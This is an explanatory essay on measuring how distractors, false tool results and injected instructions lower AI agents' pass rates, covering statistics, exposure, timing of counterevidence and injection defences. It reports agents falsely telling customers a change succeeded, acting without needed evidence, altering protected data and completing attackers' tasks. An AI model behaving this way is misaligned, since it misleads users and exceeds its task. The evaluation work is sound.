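| Absolute fall | 16 points | 20 points | DeepSeek |
| Relative fall | 34% | 25% | GPT-5.2 |
| Failures per 100 runs | 53 → 69 | 19 → 39 | DeepSeek |

GPT-5.2 lost a smaller share of its successes than DeepSeek, but its failures doubled, while DeepSeek's rose by less than a third. The absolute fall in pass rate, in percentage points, is the number of extra failures to expect per hundred runs. The relative fall better measures how much of its existing ability an agent keeps under noise.

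Xu and colleagues prefer relative drops because an agent with a low clean score has few points to lose and so can look robust. On Toolathlon, Kimi-K3 fell from 32.0 to 23.0 and Hunyuan-3-High from 16.0 to 8.3. Hunyuan lost fewer points (7.7 against 9.0) but a much larger share of its clean score (48% against 28%).

Relative falls, however, swing widely when the clean score is low. Hunyuan's clean score of 16.0 corresponds to four of the 25 tasks. With the same noisy score, its relative fall would have been 31% if it had solved three clean tasks, or 59% if it had solved five.

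The average relative fall across several agents can be calculated from their average scores or by averaging each agent's own relative fall. Xu and colleagues use the first method to report a fall of 26.4% on Toolathlon, where the average score dropped from 25.0 to 18.4. The second method gives 29.9% for the same ten models, because it counts every model equally and the weakest models tended to lose the largest shares of their scores. On APEX-Agents, the two methods give almost the same result, at 21.8% and 21.6%.

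Someone choosing an agent for a messy inbox needs the pass rate under noise more than either measure of how far the rate falls. Qwen3-Max with reasoning led o3 by 17 points on clean τ²-bench tasks, 87% to 70%, but trailed by one point with tool noise, 56% to 57%. One point is too small to show that o3 is better under noise, but Qwen3-Max's large lead had disappeared. Looking only at the fall can also mislead, because an agent that solves 20% of tasks with or without noise shows no fall but still fails 80% of them.

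### How one low score can dominate an average

Lee and colleagues combine each model's eleven NoisyBench scores with the harmonic mean, which for $n$ scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

$$H = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{x_n}}$$

The arithmetic mean simply adds the scores and divides by $n$. The two are close when the scores are similar, but a score near zero pulls the harmonic mean down sharply, because its reciprocal is so large. These are the falls under each method:

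| Model and distractor | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, lookalikes | 32.4 → 6.3 (−81%) | 48.5 → 26.8 (−45%) |
| The same model, random documents | 32.4 → 11.6 (−64%) | 48.5 → 36.2 (−25%) |
| The same model, random chats | 32.4 → 23.0 (−29%) | 48.5 → 37.2 (−23%) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, lookalikes | 77.8 → 48.0 (−38%) | 80.2 → 57.0 (−29%) |

With lookalikes, the small DeepSeek model scored 0.8 on TauBench retail. The reciprocal of that score is 1.25, and the reciprocals of all eleven scores add up to 1.74, so retail accounts for 72% of the sum. Without the retail tasks, the harmonic mean falls by 51% instead of 81%. Even a retail score of 1.6, still close to total failure, would have reduced the drop from 81% to 70%.

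The choice of average also changes how the two types of noise compare. Random documents hurt this model more than twice as much as random chats did by the harmonic mean, but only about as much by the arithmetic mean. Most of the apparent difference comes from the retail tasks, where the model scored 1.7 with documents and 6.1 with chats.

Lee and colleagues' ranking of the models is almost the same under both methods. With lookalikes, gpt-oss-120b has the smallest relative fall and the small DeepSeek model the largest under either method, and only the two Qwen models change places. The harmonic mean is reasonable for someone who needs a model that is never terrible at anything. But it is a poor basis for saying a model lost 80% of its performance, because most readers will take that to mean four in five correct answers disappeared.

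### Repeated runs can hide or magnify a fall

Testers who run each task several times can report pass^k, the chance that all $k$ runs succeed, or pass@k, the chance that at least one does. Pass^k became common through the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, whose successor Sierra's *𝜏²-bench* introduces. For a task with success probability $p$ in each independent run,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

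Suppose noise lowers an agent's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.7 on every task. The three measures then give very different impressions:

| Measure | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| pass@4 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| pass^4 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

Pass@4 barely changes, while pass^4 loses 41% of its value. Pass@4 suits work where someone can try several times and recognise a good result, such as code with reliable tests. Pass^4 is closer to what Dana cares about, because Dana's assistant edits a live calendar and doesn't get four attempts, and Dana may ask for something similar every week.

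The effect of noise on pass@4 and pass^4 also depends on whether the harm is spread across many tasks or concentrated in a few. Suppose the agent always solves eight of ten tasks and never solves the other two, and noise makes one more task impossible. The single-run rate again falls from 0.8 to 0.7, but now pass@4 and pass^4 also fall from 0.8 to 0.7. A tester who reports both measures can therefore tell whether noise made the agent unreliable on many tasks or unable to solve a few.

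Both measures have to be calculated for each task before averaging. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the usual formulas. If an agent passed a task in $c$ of $r$ runs, that task's two values are

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{r}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{r-c}{k}\Big/\binom{r}{k}$$

Each task's scores are based on all the possible ways of choosing $k$ runs from the $r$ that took place. Pass^k is the fraction of these choices in which every run succeeds, and pass@k is the fraction in which at least one does. If an agent passed a task in three of four runs, for instance, there are six possible pairs of runs. Both runs succeed in three of the pairs, and at least one succeeds in all six, so the task contributes 0.5 to pass^2 and 1 to pass@2. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

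#### Twenty runs of every task

Results from ThinkingBox show how far apart these measures can be, even without added noise. Microsoft released this test environment with 507 business tasks in retail, travel, insurance, banking and consulting. In one task, a hotel guest wants a quiet room, and the agent passes only if the request is in the booking record and the support ticket has the correct resolution. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* reports results for twelve models that each attempted every task 20 times from the same starting records.

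GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate, at 65.36%. It solved 91.12% of the tasks at least once but only 25.25% (128 tasks) every time. It had mixed results on 334 tasks and never solved the remaining 45.

Putting 65.36% into the formula for a single task gives a pass^20 of 0.02%. The real figure is more than a thousand times higher because the tasks differ so much in difficulty.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 had nearly the same pass rate, 37.91% and 37.66%, but Opus solved 70 tasks in all 20 runs, while Kimi solved 16. Opus also failed 152 tasks in every run, compared with 80 for Kimi. If noise lowered both pass rates by ten points, the effect on users could differ considerably between the two models, and a single-run score would not show this.

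The NoisyBench average mixes the two measures, since Lee and colleagues use pass^k for the two TauBench datasets and pass@k for the other nine. The same loss of per-run success therefore looks larger on TauBench than on the other datasets. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) is clearer because it treats reliability as a function of the number of runs that must succeed, the amount of change to the task, and the rate of tool failures, so a reader can see how the score changes with each one separately.

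### Failures among tasks that an agent had solved

Some testers look only at the tasks an agent solved in the clean condition and count how many it fails under noise. This excludes tasks that were too hard for the agent even without noise. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) used this measure on 519 tasks across seven copies of familiar kinds of website, such as email, shopping and travel booking.

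Each agent did every task once on the normal site and once with a controlled change. Some changes were distractors, such as near-identical products or phishing emails. Others were faults, most commonly a false success message when nothing had been saved. A person can work around all of these changes. With the changes in place, the six agents that read the page as text failed between 39.6% and 68.0% of the tasks they had solved on the normal site, averaging 49.4%.

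These numbers are larger than the ordinary relative falls. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 72.1% to 44.5%, a relative fall of 38%, but it failed 41.7% of the tasks it had solved before. For GPT-5.4-mini the two figures are 54% and 68.0%. The measures differ because some tasks changed in the other direction:

| Number of tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on the normal site | 374 | 172 |
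| Of these, failed on the changed site | 156 | 117 |
| Solved only on the changed site | 13 | 24 |

A false "saved" message or an extra phishing email is unlikely to help an agent, so most of the tasks in the last row probably reflect luck. The same luck can also make an agent fail a task it solved once, even if the website hasn't changed.

#### Why a second clean run is necessary

An agent that solves each task with probability 0.8 and ignores distractors will still fail, in a noisy run, about 20% of the tasks it solved in a clean run. A tester who expects no such failures would wrongly blame the noise for all of them. A second clean run shows how often these failures occur without noise, and only failures beyond that rate are evidence that the noise did harm.

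LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* reports two runs of Qwen3.7 Max with the same setup on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The model scored 70.6% and 72.8%. Although the totals differed by only 2.2 percentage points, 53 tasks changed result. Together, these figures imply that 21 of the 353 tasks solved in the first run, or 6%, failed in the second.

The share of solved tasks that an agent would fail on a rerun can be much higher for other agents and tasks. On ThinkingBox, it would be 24% for GPT-5.4 if the model were equally likely to succeed on each of its 334 mixed tasks. This is the highest value consistent with the published totals. The more the model's chance of success varied between mixed tasks, the lower the true rate is.

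A baseline of 6% or even 24% would still leave a large effect for Yin and colleagues' agents. If the changes to the websites made no difference, an agent should lose and gain roughly equal numbers of tasks, but Gemini lost 156 and gained 13. The baseline matters more where the effect is small. When the change hid the obvious button or link, the six agents' pass rates fell by only 7 points on average, yet they failed 34% of the tasks they had solved before the change. Much of that 34% could be ordinary variation between runs.

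Yin and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, using the same 140 tasks in three rounds. The drop was 27.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 (standard deviation 1.4) and 27.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (standard deviation 2.5), so the average drop is stable. A tester could use the three clean rounds to calculate how often each agent failed a task that it had solved in another clean round.

People vary from attempt to attempt too. In the same study, human pass rates on the first attempt at each task fell from 76.4% on the clean versions to 66.4% on the changed ones. When a second person repeated 35 of the tasks, the two people's practised attempts had the same outcome only 69% of the time. "Failed after success" would therefore overstate the effect of noise on people as well, especially because different people did the clean and changed versions of each task.

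### Should a run with a wrong turn count as a success?

An agent can make a mistake because of noise and still reach the right result. Dana's assistant might move the client meeting to 13 May, notice that it used the wrong client's email, and correct the date to 14 May. The grader passes the run because the final calendar is correct.

Wang and colleagues propose a stricter measure that they call stability-gated success. For a run with $T$ steps $s_1, \dots, s_T$, the score is

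$$\text{SGA} = I_{\text{task}} \times \prod_{i=1}^{T} I_{\text{step}}(s_i)$$

Here $I_{\text{task}}$ is 1 if the final outcome is correct, and $I_{\text{step}}(s_i)$ is 1 if step $i$ is valid and consistent with the task. Each is otherwise 0, so one invalid step makes the product 0. The product is calculated for each run, so its average is the share of runs with a correct outcome and no invalid steps, unlike TAB's product of two separate rates.

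An assistant would fail under this measure if it reached the right date by luck, but also if it corrected its own mistake. That may be fair if the client received an invitation for the wrong day, but many users would be happy with an agent that notices its errors.

The larger problem is that someone or something has to judge every step. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1% of valid steps. A flawless 20-step run without noise then has a $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, chance of passing. If noise makes the agent take 40 steps, because it checks more emails before acting, its chance drops 15 points to 67%, even though it has done nothing wrong. Accepting wrong steps would make agents look better than they are.

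The judge's instructions can also bias the comparison. Wang and colleagues describe an invalid step as one that shows a "noise-induced deviation", but the same wrong step can also occur in a clean run. A judge that checks for the influence of noise only when noise is present will mark more steps invalid in the noisy condition. Testers could check for this by having people review a sample of steps from both conditions and comparing the judge's error rates. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that judging whole trajectories takes a lot of computation.

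Microsoft recommends almost the reverse for ThinkingBox: "Test outcomes, not trajectories". A test that requires a fixed order of tool calls would fail an agent that reads the support ticket first or retries after a temporary error. ThinkingBox instead compares the records the agent leaves behind with the expected ones. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the paper on the benchmark, lists extra side effects that violate policy among the failures it aims to detect.

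A thorough check of the final records can find many harmful mistakes without a step judge. Yin and colleagues check both that the required changes happened and that protected data stayed the same. In 18% of the failures they classified for text-reading agents, the agent made every required change but also altered something it should have left alone. But a final check misses mistakes that don't show in the final records, so stability-gated success is useful to report alongside the pass rate. If it replaced the pass rate, readers couldn't tell a wrong result from a right one reached awkwardly.

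### A paired comparison with a confidence interval

Even a well-chosen measure needs an estimate of its uncertainty. Bjarnason and colleagues ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories in total. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and some variation remained at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choices. A drop of two or three points between one clean run and one noisy run could therefore easily be due to chance.

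Suppose a tester runs Dana's assistant on ten different office tasks, five times without noise and five times with it. These invented results show how many of the five runs passed:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 34 |
| Noisy | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 27 |
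| Change | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −7 |

The pass rate falls from 68% to 54%, or 14 points. A paired comparison uses the bottom row, which has one change for each task. The steps are:

1. Convert each change to points. One run in five is 20 points, so the changes range from −40 to +20.
2. Calculate their standard deviation, which is 19.0 points.
3. Divide by the square root of the number of tasks. This gives a standard error of $19.0/\sqrt{10} = 6.0$ points.
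4. Multiply by 2.26, the value from the $t$ distribution for ten tasks and 95% confidence, to get a margin of 13.6 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the fall is therefore 14 ± 13.6 points, or 0.4 to 27.6. A fall is more likely than not, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no harm to a very large amount.

If the tester had treated the clean and noisy tasks as two unrelated groups, the standard error would have been 15.3 points and the interval would have run from −18 to 46. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. For this agent, task 1 is easy and task 10 is impossible in both conditions, and subtracting within each task removes those differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) argues for paired analysis when comparing two models, and the method works equally well for one model in two conditions.

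A common shortcut treats the 50 clean and 50 noisy runs as 100 independent observations. That gives a standard error of 9.7 points, which is too small for the unpaired comparison because five runs of one task tend to have similar results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, avoids this by resampling whole tasks. It draws ten tasks at random from the ten, allowing repeats, recalculates the fall in pass rate, and does this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the interval. The method also works for relative falls and pass^k, which have no simple interval formula, but it tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are only ten tasks.

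Published margins of error often cover less uncertainty than readers may assume. Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation between runs of about 2 points, which doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing a small sample of tasks. Their clean airline scores are all multiples of 1/48, which fits 12 tasks with four runs each. Passing one more or one fewer task would change a run's score by 8.3 points, so four such runs could not have a standard deviation of 2 points. The reported figures may be some other statistic. Whatever they are, a different set of 12 tasks could easily move the scores by more than 2 points.

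#### How many runs and tasks?

Running each task more times reduces the uncertainty caused by random variation between an agent's runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where a paired comparison of two models has a standard error of about 4 points. Averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to 1 or 2 points.

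However, extra runs can't make up for a narrow choice of tasks. If the changes vary as much as in the invented example, a tester needs about 28 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 10 points, and about 113 tasks for a fall of 5 points.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small p-value doesn't make a comparison of two single runs reliable. That is a little too strong when the tasks are independent, since the variation between tasks already includes chance variation in the agent's performance on each one. The warning does apply when something affects a whole run. If the tester runs every clean task on Monday and every noisy task on Tuesday, when the model's servers are slow, the difference between the days will look like an effect of noise in a paired test. Alternating clean and noisy runs prevents this.

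A tester can also check the whole procedure with a null test, in which the true effect is known to be zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. For a distractor test, the tester would compare two sets of clean runs. If the analysis often finds a fall in the pass rate between them, the analysis is flawed.

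Two agents' falls in pass rate may be nearly equal even when only one is clearly above zero, so the difference between them needs its own interval. When both agents have done the same tasks, the tester can subtract one agent's change from the other's on each task and calculate an interval for the average of those differences. Testing many types of noise also raises the chance of a false alarm. With twelve independent types and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%, so *evalci* adjusts for the number of comparisons.

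All of these calculations need the number of passes on each task, which few papers report. With the invented counts, pass^2 falls from 56% to 34% under noise, while pass@2 falls only from 80% to 74%. The counts also give a baseline for tasks the agent had solved. After a clean run passes, a second clean run of the same task fails 18% of the time and a noisy run fails 33% of the time, so the noise accounts for about 15 of the 33 points.

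## When is a lower pass rate evidence of distraction?

A lower pass rate is good evidence of distraction if the agent saw the distractor, the task was still solvable, the agent received the evidence it needed before acting, and nothing else differed between the clean and noisy runs. Many tests check only some of these conditions.

Suppose Dana's assistant moves the client meeting correctly in nine of ten clean runs and in five of ten noisy ones. The four extra failures could each have a different explanation:

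- The email search was slow, and the assistant ran out of time before it opened any of the added messages.
- The tester had added Dana's remark about the wedding, so the assistant asked a sensible question and the grader failed it.
- The assistant moved the meeting to 13 May after reading only the Marlow Floors email.
- The assistant read both clients' emails and still chose 13 May.

The slow search and the wedding remark have nothing to do with distraction. The assistant that read only the Marlow Floors email was probably misled by it, but might have chosen correctly if it had kept searching. Only the assistant that read both emails clearly chose the distractor over the evidence.

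### Checking that only the noise changed

Adding noise can change a task even when the task remains solvable. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues, 2026) proposes that testers write a "task contract", which a program checks before any agent runs. The contract lists the facts that must stay the same, the edits that testers may make, and what counts as finishing the task. Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice to payee A. Adding a note that tells it to pay B leaves the task unchanged, but replacing A with B in the trusted record creates a new task.

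Simpler checks can reject valid tasks and accept invalid ones. One such check replays a saved solution. Of 96 altered tasks, 64 were valid, but the saved solution worked on only 32 of those because the other 32 needed a backup route. It also worked on 16 invalid tasks, in which the definition of success had changed.

Another check measures how similar the altered text is to the original. Swapping one payee for another changes very little text, so this check accepted 75–100% of such changes while rejecting 24–45% of valid notes. With one version of the check, attacks on a small Mistral model seemed to succeed on all 64 tasks, but on 38 of them, every success came from a case where the task itself had changed. These were security tests, but a distractor test that accidentally changed the client's date would have the same problem.

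Changing a single tool result is the strictest way to keep everything else the same. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, replayed identical actions up to one order lookup, altered what the lookup returned, and measured which action Qwen3-8B was most likely to take next. Among tasks where the model had some doubt about its next step, an error message changed the most likely action in 15 of 22 cases, a false order status in 6 of 20, and a false payment identifier in none of 16. The altered result must have caused these changes, because everything before it was the same. But because the agent doesn't choose its own path, this design can't show how much the noise lowers success on the whole task.

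In full runs, testers can look for where a failure began. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) separates the visible error from its earliest source. For example, an agent may fill in the wrong details because it had already picked the wrong tool. The scorer also flags failures that began outside the stage the noise was meant to affect. This helps rule out some explanations, but agents make the same mistakes in clean runs, so testers still need the clean comparison, repeated runs and, for long distractors, neutral text of the same length.

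### Did the agent see the correction in time?

In *SSCBench* (October 2026), He, Dong and colleagues studied the timing of evidence in 1,191 runs across five models. They injected false facts into retail and airline tasks. Three of the four kinds of fault changed a value that a tool returned: the date of a return flight, the type of payment, or the option a customer had ordered. The fourth blocked a change to a reservation while the tool still reported success.

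The researchers define valid counterevidence as information in the agent's context that meets five conditions:

1. Its source is at least as authoritative as the source of the false fact.
2. It concerns the same person, order or other entity.
3. It concerns the same state or request.
4. The injection has not altered it to agree with the false fact.
5. Together with what the agent already knows, it is enough to contradict the false fact.

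A related lookup may therefore not be enough. A product page lists the available options, but the agent can't use it to correct an order without knowing which option the customer bought.

First use is the first time after the injection that a message, tool call or handoff depends on the affected fact, whether or not the agent uses the fact correctly. A call that only looks up the fact doesn't normally count. An agent adopts the error if it treats the false value as true at least once. The researchers included a case only if an agent working normally could have seen the counterevidence before first use.

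#### The airline example

A customer asks an agent to change a flight. The researchers' example has two runs with the same fault:

| Order of events | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent requests the change | The agent requests the change |
| 2 | The tool reports success, but the reservation is unchanged | The tool reports success, but the reservation is unchanged |
| 3 | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed | The agent looks up the reservation, which shows the old flight |
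| 4 | The agent looks up the reservation, which shows the old flight | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed |

The customer gets the same false message in both runs. In Run A, the agent sends it before the counterevidence appears, when it has little reason to doubt the tool. In Run B, the old flight is already in the agent's context when it sends the message, so only Run B shows an agent relying on a false fact despite having seen the correction.

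He and colleagues' main analysis includes 141 runs with this fault. The agent adopted the error in 101 of them. The correction appeared at some point in 44 of those 101 runs, but it came before first use in only 17 and afterwards in the other 27. The results for the separate models imply this breakdown:

| When the unchanged reservation appeared | Runs | Runs that adopted the error |
|---|---|---|
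| Before first use | 57 | 17 |
| After first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents adopted the error in 72% of runs overall, but in only 30% of runs where they had seen the correction in time. Most of the failures came from not checking, which is a different problem from ignoring evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never looked at the reservation in its 30 runs and adopted the error every time. GPT-5.6-luna looked in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the error once.

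Agents that check early may also be more careful in other ways, so the table alone doesn't show that checking prevented errors. An experiment gives better evidence. When the researchers removed a cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation again, timely corrections fell from 54 of 115 runs to none, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115.

An agent may not use evidence even when it sees it in time. The tool result that gave the false return date also included an outbound flight that made that date impossible, but all 149 agents adopted the date anyway. This is much stronger evidence of a failure to use available information, although the outbound flight shows only that the date is wrong and doesn't give the correct one.

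A check at the end of the run would miss much of this. In the reservation runs, 27 agents saw the correction late. By the end, 26 of them no longer stood by the false claim, but they had already misinformed the customer. Another 17 agents saw the correction in time and still made the claim, and 14 of them stood by it to the end.

Timing is also hard to measure automatically. A language-model judge given details of each fault could tell fairly well whether the agent had adopted the false fact, but in runs where it had, the judge found the exact step where the agent first relied on it only 49% of the time. Three people who independently located this step agreed in 84 of 86 cases.

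For Dana's assistant, first use would usually be the calendar change. To show that the Marlow Floors email had outweighed the client's latest request, a tester would need to find that request in the assistant's context before the change.

### Agents that never meet the distractor

An agent that explores less encounters fewer distractors, so it can look robust without having resisted any. Exposure is the share of runs in which the added material appears in the agent's context. *APEX-Harm* (2026) counts an agent as exposed to an instruction if a tool result contains the requested action and its target, even if the agent ignores the instruction, but not if the agent sees only the file's name.

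*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* measured exposure for ten models. The table shows two of them with two kinds of planted cue, one that the paper labels "authority" and one that injects an instruction:

| Cue | Model | Runs that read the cue | Failure rate, all runs | Failure rate, runs that read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Qwen3.5 122B | 54% | 26% | 41% |
| Authority | GPT-5.6 luna | 92% | 39% | 42% |
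| Injection | Qwen3.5 122B | 44% | 10% | 22% |
| Injection | GPT-5.6 luna | 62% | 10% | 15% |

In the results reported by *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), Qwen seems much safer than luna with authority cues over all runs, but the two are almost equal in runs where they read the cue. With injected instructions, they look equal over all runs, but luna did better in runs where it had read the instruction. Across all ten models, the authority failure also appeared in 7.1% of runs in which the cue never reached the agent.

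Evaluators should therefore condition results on what appeared in the agent's context, as TAB's scores are. When Shahriyar and colleagues tested agents on the security benchmark AgentDojo, the agent saw the planted text in only 1,089 of the 2,592 runs that included it, so the other 58% provide no evidence that agents resist such text.

Counting only the runs in which an agent saw the distractor can create a new bias, however, because agents choose what to read. If the distractor is in the project notes and one agent opens them only when a task is difficult, the runs counted for that agent will be harder than another agent's. Testers can compare agents on tasks where both saw the distractor, or put it in a tool result that every agent has to read. They should still report the pass rate over all runs, because users benefit when an agent leaves alone a stray file it doesn't need.

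### What a score under tuned noise means

Wang and colleagues tune their noise to hurt a reference agent's performance. If an agent fails a task that is still solvable with this noise, the failure is evidence of a real weakness. The agent's score doesn't predict how often it will fail in use, because nobody selects ordinary emails and files for the harm they do. The score also isn't a worst case for agents other than the reference agent, since the noise was tuned to the reference agent's weaknesses.

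Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of distractor, and two agents both solve 80% of clean tasks. Agent A, the reference agent, is misled only by notes about the firm's usual practice, and Agent B only by old drafts.

| Condition | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes about usual practice | 40% | 80% |
| Old drafts | 80% | 20% |
| Each of the other eight kinds | 80% | 80% |
| Average over all ten kinds | 76% | 74% |

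A search that tunes noise against Agent A will select the notes. Agent B then scores twice as high as Agent A, although it would score slightly lower than Agent A with the ordinary mix. Real rankings will be less distorted than this one if the same noise hurts most strong agents. Wang and colleagues could test this by tuning the noise against several reference agents and checking whether the ranking stays the same.

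### How often does the noise occur?

To estimate success in use, a tester also needs to know how common the noise is. If $C$ is the clean pass rate, $N$ the noisy pass rate and $q$ the share of real tasks with such noise, then

$$\text{expected success} = (1-q)\,C + q\,N$$

In Wang and colleagues' February 2026 results for τ²-bench, tool noise lowered Qwen3-Max with reasoning from 87% to 56% and GPT-5.2 from 81% to 61%. Which agent is better depends on $q$:

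| Share of tasks with noise | Qwen3-Max | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0% | 81.0% |
| 10% | 83.9% | 79.0% |
| 25% | 79.3% | 76.0% |
| 50% | 71.5% | 71.0% |
| 75% | 63.8% | 66.0% |
| 100% | 56.0% | 61.0% |

Qwen leads by 6 points without noise and trails by 5 with it, so the two agents are equal when $q$ is 6/(6+5), or 55%. That figure is uncertain. If Qwen's true lead without noise were 3 points, the agents would be equal at 38%, and if it were 9 points, they would be equal at 64%.

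The formula assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that noise is equally common in easy and hard tasks. If noise builds up mainly around long, difficult projects, expected success will probably be lower than the formula suggests. Each kind of noise also needs its own pass rate and its own share of tasks. For instance, the noisy scores above include outages, so the share of tasks with irrelevant emails would be the wrong $q$ for them.

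There is little data on $q$. Mild clutter seems nearly universal in programming work. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) examined 100 runs of a coding agent and found useless, repeated or no longer needed text in almost all of them. In runs by GPT-5.6-Luna, *TraceLite* (2026) found that about 42% of tool results overlapped with another result in the same run. But agents mostly collect this material themselves on benchmark tasks, and these findings don't show how often real work contains a misleading lookalike.

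Google's figure of 13% for sessions that encountered an old bug comment comes from real work, but it covers only one kind of distractor at one company. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists public bug reports about outdated tool results and crowded contexts, which show that such problems occur but not how often.

Better counts exist for explicit errors. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* reports that 5% of its customers' language-model calls returned an error in February 2026 and 2% in March. Even a low rate per call can affect many tasks. If each task takes 20 calls and each call has an independent 2% chance of an error, 33% of tasks will have at least one. The true share is probably lower because errors tend to come in bursts. Datadog's figures also count failed calls to the model rather than distractors.

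Researchers could estimate $q$ for coding agents from existing records. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 20,574 real sessions, including 5,785 from *SWE-chat* (2026), with the agents' tool calls. If researchers read a random sample of 200 sessions and found a lookalike in 40, their estimate of $q$ would be 20%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 26%. To estimate $q$ for office assistants, they would need similar records of email and calendar work.

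### When the pass rate misleads in the other direction

A clean pass rate can overstate what an agent can do. The clean version of Dana's inbox contains only the right email, so an assistant that uses the first date it finds will always pass. Adding the Marlow Floors email makes this assistant fail, but the assistant's method was already poor in the clean version.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) tested how often agents act before they have the evidence they need. For example, an agent must confirm that a charge is a duplicate before refunding it. If it refunds the right charge without checking, a grader that looks only at the outcome will still pass it. The study covered five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two harnesses. On tasks with one correct action, the agents acted too early in 37–67% of the runs in which they acted at all.

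Removing the needed evidence is a useful check for this. On 43 of these tasks, Lin and colleagues withheld a decisive record from three of the agents, and the agents still acted about half the time. In Dana's case, an assistant that moves the meeting to 14 May when the client's email is missing must be guessing or using some other clue.

Noise can also make agents do extra work without changing their pass rate. When Lin and colleagues added irrelevant records while the decisive record was missing, the three agents made 1.0 to 1.2 more information calls per run on average. The share of runs in which they acted didn't clearly change, but there were too few tasks to rule out a moderate change. With all the evidence available, the irrelevant records added an average of 1.65 calls per run for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.67 for GLM-5.2 and a statistically unclear 0.33 for Qwen3.8-Flash.

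The pass rate also leaves out unrequested actions that don't stop the agent from completing the main task. In 186 of Shahriyar and colleagues' AgentDojo runs, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. Mavali and colleagues found the same pattern with harmless distractors.

### What a benchmark report should disclose

Shahriyar and colleagues recommend reporting separately whether the task stayed valid, whether the agent saw the added text, what the agent did, and how reliable the grader is. He and colleagues add that each claim needs its own denominator. A claim about agents that ignored a correction, for example, should count only runs in which the correction arrived in time. For a distractor test, a full report would include:

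1. Examples of the noise, where it appears, how the testers made it, and any agent they tuned it against.
2. How they checked that each noisy task was still solvable and had the same correct answer, and how many tasks they removed.
3. Anything else that differed between conditions, such as context length, time limits, harness settings or the dates of the runs.
4. Clean and noisy pass rates for the same tasks, with the number of passes on each task and an interval for the difference.
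5. Separate results for distractors, false information and tool failures.
6. The share of runs in which each agent saw the distractor, with results for all runs and for exposed runs.
7. How often the needed evidence appeared before the agent first relied on the fact in question.
8. Steps, tokens and unrequested actions, including those in successful runs.
9. The grader's error rate in both conditions, measured against human judgments.
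10. The kind of real work the noise represents, and an estimate of $q$ or a statement that none exists.

Testers can't anticipate every question, so they should also publish the trajectories where privacy allows. Readers could then work out exposure, timing and extra work for themselves, which they can't do from two pass rates.

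## Can agents be made less distractible without missing what they need?

Developers can make agents less distractible, but several of the methods that remove the most distraction also remove information the agent needs. An assistant that reads only Dana's request won't archive a folder by mistake, but it also won't learn that Marlow Foods wants 14 May. To judge a method, we need to know both how much distraction it removes and how much useful information it loses, but many papers measure only the reduction in distraction.

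### Filtering what the agent reads

One approach is to check text for stray instructions before the agent reads it. Mavali and colleagues tried six defences against prompt injection on TAB, where a cue the agent needs sits beside an instruction it should ignore. Two of them, Spotlighting and RUP, put markers around tool results or add a reminder about instructions. The other four use a language model to clean tool results, detect suspicious ones, or score how well they fit the user's task.

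These are the results for GPT-5.4 mini with two of the defences:

| Defence | Runs that followed the distractor | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 36% |
| SIC | 3% | 1% |
| Task Shield | 7% | 33% |

SIC almost eliminated distraction, but it deleted the cues along with the distractors, so the agent could solve almost nothing. MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen-3.6 showed the same pattern. Spotlighting and RUP let the agents solve more but reduced distraction less.

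A filter that removes all instructions from anyone other than the user would delete the line about archiving Spring Drafts from Dana's inbox. It would also delete the client's request, "Please move our meeting to Thursday."

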